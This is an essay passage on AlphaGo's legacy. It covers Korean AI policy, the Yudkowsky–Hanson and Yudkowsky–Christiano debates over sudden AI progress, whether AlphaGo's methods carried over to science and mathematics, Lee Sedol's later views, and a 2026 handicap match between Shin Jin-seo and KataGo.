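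Legislation took longer than spending. After the match, members of the National Assembly proposed several AI bills, mostly to promote the technology, and all of them lapsed in May 2020. The match had helped make AI a priority for the state, but the pressure to regulate it came largely from elsewhere. Interest in stricter rules grew after a scandal over Lee Luda, a chatbot released in December 2020. The chatbot made discriminatory remarks, and its developer had used private conversations without proper consent. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The act promotes the industry but also places duties on companies whose AI can seriously affect people's lives or rights.

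McFaul and colleagues ranked South Korea third in the world for AI patents between 2010 and 2021, but only eleventh for research papers, behind Japan and Italy. Patent counts measure how much companies file, not how good their AI is, and about half of this period came before the match. The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index credits South Korea with five notable AI models, according to Kwon Bo-kyung's analysis for the research institute of the steelmaker POSCO, *한국 AI 산업의 위상과 도약 과제* (2026). That is a respectable number for a country of its size, but large investments by companies and later governments probably contributed more to it than the 256 billion won that Park's plan added.

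## What have later writers used the match to show about AI?

Later writers have used AlphaGo to argue that AI can overtake people suddenly, that its methods would work far beyond Go, and that nobody can beat such a machine. Each claim is partly right. AlphaGo's successors were about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, but Go programs had taken more than thirty years to climb from beginner level. The methods have carried over best to problems where a computer can check the answer. Amateurs who learned an odd strategy have beaten strong Go programs without a handicap, though the best human player needed one to win by more normal means.

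### Can AI overtake people suddenly?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years before AlphaGo about whether one AI system could improve so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought this could happen, mainly because an AI might redesign itself. Hanson expected AI to advance through the slow build-up of knowledge about particular fields and of specialised components from many companies, so that no single system could get far ahead.

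Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, returned to his debate with Hanson in light of AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games. He pointed out that DeepMind had thrown away centuries of human Go knowledge and the program had become stronger. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view, such accumulated knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains. DeepMind had also pulled ahead by itself, with a fairly simple program and no market of suppliers. Without redesigning themselves, Go programs had gone in two years from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind had more or less lost interest.

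He somewhat exaggerated how weak the earlier programs were, since Crazy Stone had beaten a leading professional in 2014 with a four-stone head start. But the speed of the change is hard to dispute.

An obvious objection is that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn everything it needs by playing itself. Yudkowsky replied that people had the same closed system to learn from, yet took centuries to learn less than AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. Someone on Hanson's side could answer that some facts about the real world are very hard to discover, however fast one thinks. Yudkowsky wanted anyone relying on that claim to state it openly and watch for evidence against it, because he thought the world would end if it were false.

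Yudkowsky also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, and had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". In his view, this meant that reality was even further from Hanson's position than he was. But losing a bet is weak evidence of a sudden jump. In 2021 he recalled siding with superforecasters who gave AlphaGo about a 20% chance of beating Lee, whereas the public forecasting sites had made it the favourite.

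Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was answering a different question. Hanson doubted that one system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy, but he had never denied that a program could improve quickly at one task. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was an impressive new one, but he saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, or even close to the last. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and Hanson thought managing this complexity was usually harder than finding the right few tools.

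This is a good reply to the claim that AlphaGo Zero settled the debate. It's less convincing as a reason to treat the program as almost no evidence, because DeepMind had replaced complicated, hand-built Go knowledge with something simpler. Hanson also estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too slow. But several competing companies have built today's general-purpose models, and none has left the others far behind, which is closer to what he expected.

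### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Yudkowsky argued about AlphaGo in more quantitative terms in September 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to become powerful fairly gradually. Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an extremely capable system, somebody will have built a slightly worse one, which will already have had large effects on the world. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo should have made Christiano less confident in this view.

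Christiano started from the long-run rate at which Go programs had improved, about one stone a year. The best programs of 2012 were at about 4 or 5 dan on the amateur scale. He put the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later four or five stones above them, and attributed one of those stones to the extra hardware it used during play. That is almost exactly the long-run rate. The best humans were only one or two stones stronger than that AlphaGo, and DeepMind could cover much of that gap with more computing power. So he did not consider the win over Lee much of a discontinuity, meaning a jump well above the trend.

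AlphaGo Zero was harder to fit into this picture. Christiano first guessed that it was five or six years ahead of schedule, but then he redid the calculation in Elo points. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, and he put DeepMind's best system about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so it represented

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

in only five years, which put it 11 years ahead. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware and a little more because ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate differences between strong programs. This gave seven to nine years, but his best guess after considering everything was about ten, and he agreed that this was a lot more than five.

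On these figures, the program that beat Lee was fairly close to the trend, while the one DeepMind announced nineteen months later was about a decade ahead of it. Much of the disagreement about whether AlphaGo was a sudden jump comes from treating the two programs as one.

Yudkowsky suspected that measuring progress in stones was a way of making it look smooth in hindsight. He considered the rise from 5-dan amateur to top professional in four years an enormous leap. Christiano answered that the graph he was using predated AlphaGo, and that he used "stone" only as a name for a fixed number of Elo points. His final estimate did not depend on stones.

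They disagreed more deeply about why the jump was possible. Christiano thought it was because hardly anyone had invested in computer Go, so a rich company could make many years of progress at once. He expected AI in general to progress in smaller steps, because when a technology is worth a lot of money, many firms compete to improve it and somebody has usually taken the easy gains already.

Yudkowsky answered that AlphaGo broke the trend in playing strength even though it contained only a little new technology. Steady progress in the underlying technology therefore doesn't guarantee steady progress in the results. This is true, but AlphaGo is a slightly awkward example, because DeepMind's spending and staff also far exceeded those of earlier Go projects.

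One reader of the debate raised a better objection to Christiano, that companies might be competing to improve the wrong ability. The ability that eventually matters most could be worth little until it is nearly complete. Few firms would then invest in it, and it could improve suddenly even in a crowded industry.

Christiano was also frustrated that Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo as a point in his favour without naming similar events they could bet on. His frustration seems fair, since Yudkowsky had not predicted AlphaGo either.

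### Thirty years and thirty-six hours

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, tried to measure how long programs take to get from the level of a human beginner to that of a champion. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that this took more than thirty years in Go. The first Go program dates from 1968, and programs were probably better than beginners by 1987. Grace treated 2017, the year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, as a reasonable date for passing the best humans. The early dates are rough because the first programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

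Steady progress is compatible with a very fast finish, partly because of how Go ranks work. The amateur scale has 37 ranks, from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan, so a program gaining one rank a year would need almost four decades to climb it. Professional ranks are much closer together, so at the same speed the program would pass from the weakest professionals to the strongest in a few years. People who followed only professional Go would think it had appeared suddenly.

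Progress also sped up at the end. AlphaGo gained 595 Elo points between its matches with Fan and Lee, equal to about three years of progress at the old rate.

People needed thirty years to find good enough methods and build fast enough computers, but once one of those methods existed, AlphaGo Zero used it to go from random play to superhuman play in 36 hours. So even after decades of warning from weak programs, a training run can produce a program that no human can match very soon after it starts. The weak programs also gave little indication of when the right method would arrive, as the forecasts from 2014 showed.

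### Did the methods carry over to other fields?

Sarah Dean, who teaches a course on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at Cornell University, writes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) that, from a technical point of view, "the only problem with Go is scale". The rules are fixed and known exactly, chance plays no part, and the only reward is a win or a loss at the end. In principle, a computer could solve the game by searching every line of play.

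DeepMind dealt with the scale by combining mostly existing methods, with a lot of careful engineering. Dean largely agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "a very, very simple program" in the documentary about the match.

Few real problems have exact rules and a clear winner, as Go does. A company cannot practice on its customers millions of times, and a doctor often doesn't know for years whether a treatment was the right one. If AlphaGo depended on these features of Go, its methods might be of little use elsewhere.

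DeepMind's founder takes nearly the opposite view. In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the tenth anniversary, Hassabis (2026) credits the match with starting the modern era of AI and links it to much of the company's later work in science and mathematics. He lists AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel Prize; AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements; and AlphaEvolve, which looks for better algorithms. He adds that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, use some techniques from AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero.

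The two accounts agree on AlphaProof. Hassabis calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design because it combines a language model with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning. Together with another DeepMind system, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AlphaProof works on formal statements, for which a computer can check every step of a proof. This makes the mathematics similar to Go, since the rules are exact and a proof is either valid or invalid.

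Later writers disagree about how much AlphaGo contributed to AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve. Dean doubts that either inherited its main ideas from AlphaGo, despite the names. She seems to be right about AlphaFold, at least, because it learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already worked out, not by playing against itself. Hassabis's account is compatible with this. He mostly describes AlphaGo as having convinced DeepMind that the technology was ready for scientific problems, which may have mattered a great deal to the company but doesn't imply that the later systems used AlphaGo's methods.

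AlphaEvolve is harder to judge. Hassabis compares its search through possible programs to AlphaGo's search for a move, and calls its discovery of a new way to multiply matrices a move 37 moment. The two systems do resemble each other, but only loosely, because many programs search through possibilities and keep the good ones. AlphaGo's particular contribution was to guide the search with policy and value networks.

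DeepMind also spent several years removing the parts of AlphaGo that were specific to Go. AlphaZero learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, by the same method it used to learn Go. MuZero, published in 2020, learned to play Atari video games without being given the rules, by building its own model of what would happen next. MuZero is probably the best answer to the objection that AlphaGo's approach works only when someone can write down the rules.

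But the gains were modest when DeepMind applied MuZero outside games. Dean cites improvements of about 4% both in compressing YouTube videos and in allocating memory on chips. Systems built for a single problem did better, with gains of 5–30% in areas such as chip layout and sorting routines. A few per cent can be worth a lot of money at YouTube's scale, but it is far smaller than the change from amateur to superhuman play. This may be partly because engineers had already worked hard on these problems, so there was less left to gain.

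A computer can test solutions to nearly all of these problems quickly and automatically. It can measure the size of a video file, count the steps in an algorithm or check a formal proof, and it can do this millions of times during training. Where the test is slow or requires judgement, AlphaGo's influence is less clear. Hassabis describes an "AI co-scientist" whose agents debate scientific hypotheses with one another. This is a little like self-play, but an experiment has to settle the debate, whereas the rules of Go determine who wins a game.

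Even among games, some took much longer than Go. AlphaZero's method assumes that both players can see the whole position, but in Stratego, a board wargame, players hide the identity of their pieces from each other. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) reported only this September that a new system had beaten human experts and outperformed more expensive models. Stratego still has fixed rules and a winner, so even a fairly closed game can need different methods.

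Hassabis doesn't think AlphaGo's techniques are enough for AI as general as a human mind. He would combine them with models of the physical world and specialised tools. He also says that real invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go, which is a much higher standard than finding a surprising move in an existing game.

### "An entity that cannot be defeated"

Lee's view of AlphaGo became much bleaker after the match. On the day he lost the last game, he said it was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*). When he retired in November 2019, he told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN 2019). He had good reason to change his mind, because AlphaGo's successors had become far stronger in the meantime.

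Lee also became more modest about his one win. In 2019 he attributed it to a bug, which roughly matches DeepMind's explanation that the networks had underrated his 78th move. He later said on a television show that he had been lucky, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*.

The tenth anniversary brought Lee, now a professor at the science university UNIST, back into public view. In an interview published in August 2026 by the South Korean daily Financial News, he laughed as he called himself, in a way, the first person of the AI era to lose his job. He had learned Go as an art without correct answers, and he had wanted to show other players new directions and inspire them. He felt this was no longer possible once everyone had to study and follow the machines, with what amounted to an answer sheet, and his profession lost its meaning for him.

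Lee would play the match again and considers it an honour to have been the first. He regrets knowing so little about AI and preparing so badly, and he thinks better preparation might have changed a lot.

In a lecture in July 2026, Lee Sedol said that the strongest players make the best use of AI and that the gap between them and everyone else has grown, according to Seoul Shinmun's *'알파고 대국' 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026). He described AI as overwhelming in limited fields and thought people should set the direction. Financial News reported that, at a conference that September, he compared the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, widely considered the best player today, to that between heaven and earth. He took Go as proof that people improve quickly when they understand AI and learn from it.

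Taken literally, though, his 2019 statement turned out to be wrong. In 2022 and 2023, researchers found that Go programs far stronger than any human lose to certain unusual strategies, and that amateurs can learn these strategies and use them to win without handicap stones. Researchers later tested several defences, which helped against the known attacks but did not reliably stop new ones. A program can evidently be much better than people at normal Go and still have weaknesses that a normal opponent would almost never find.

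This gives some support to Lee's regret about his preparation. But the researchers found the weakness by training another program to look for it over a huge number of games against the target program. Lee had no such access to AlphaGo, and he was very unlikely to find a comparable flaw by studying its games against Fan Hui.

Shin took a more conventional approach in July 2026, playing three games against KataGo, a strong open-source program. A textbook publisher and the Korea Economic Daily organised the event so that humans and AI could play each other again ten years after AlphaGo, according to Jeong (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*. Shin won 2–1 with two handicap stones and far more thinking time than the program. Because of these advantages, his win was not the reversal of 2016 suggested by the title of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced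 AI engine*.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how he might do without the stones. A 2–1 score corresponds to a lead of about 120 Elo points. DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo counted one handicap stone as about 230 points, so two are worth about 460. Without them, Shin would go from 120 points ahead to 340 behind, and his expected score per game would be

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(340/400)) ≈ 0.12

or about one win in eight. This is probably too generous. He would still have the extra thinking time, and a stone is likely to be worth more between very strong players, who waste less of the advantage. At 400 points a stone, his expected score falls to about 2%. Three games are also far too few to measure either side's strength, and one different result would have changed the estimate a great deal.

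Shin, or anyone else, is therefore unlikely to win an even match against KataGo by playing normally. An amateur who had learned one of the unusual strategies might well have a better chance, at least against a version without defences against it.
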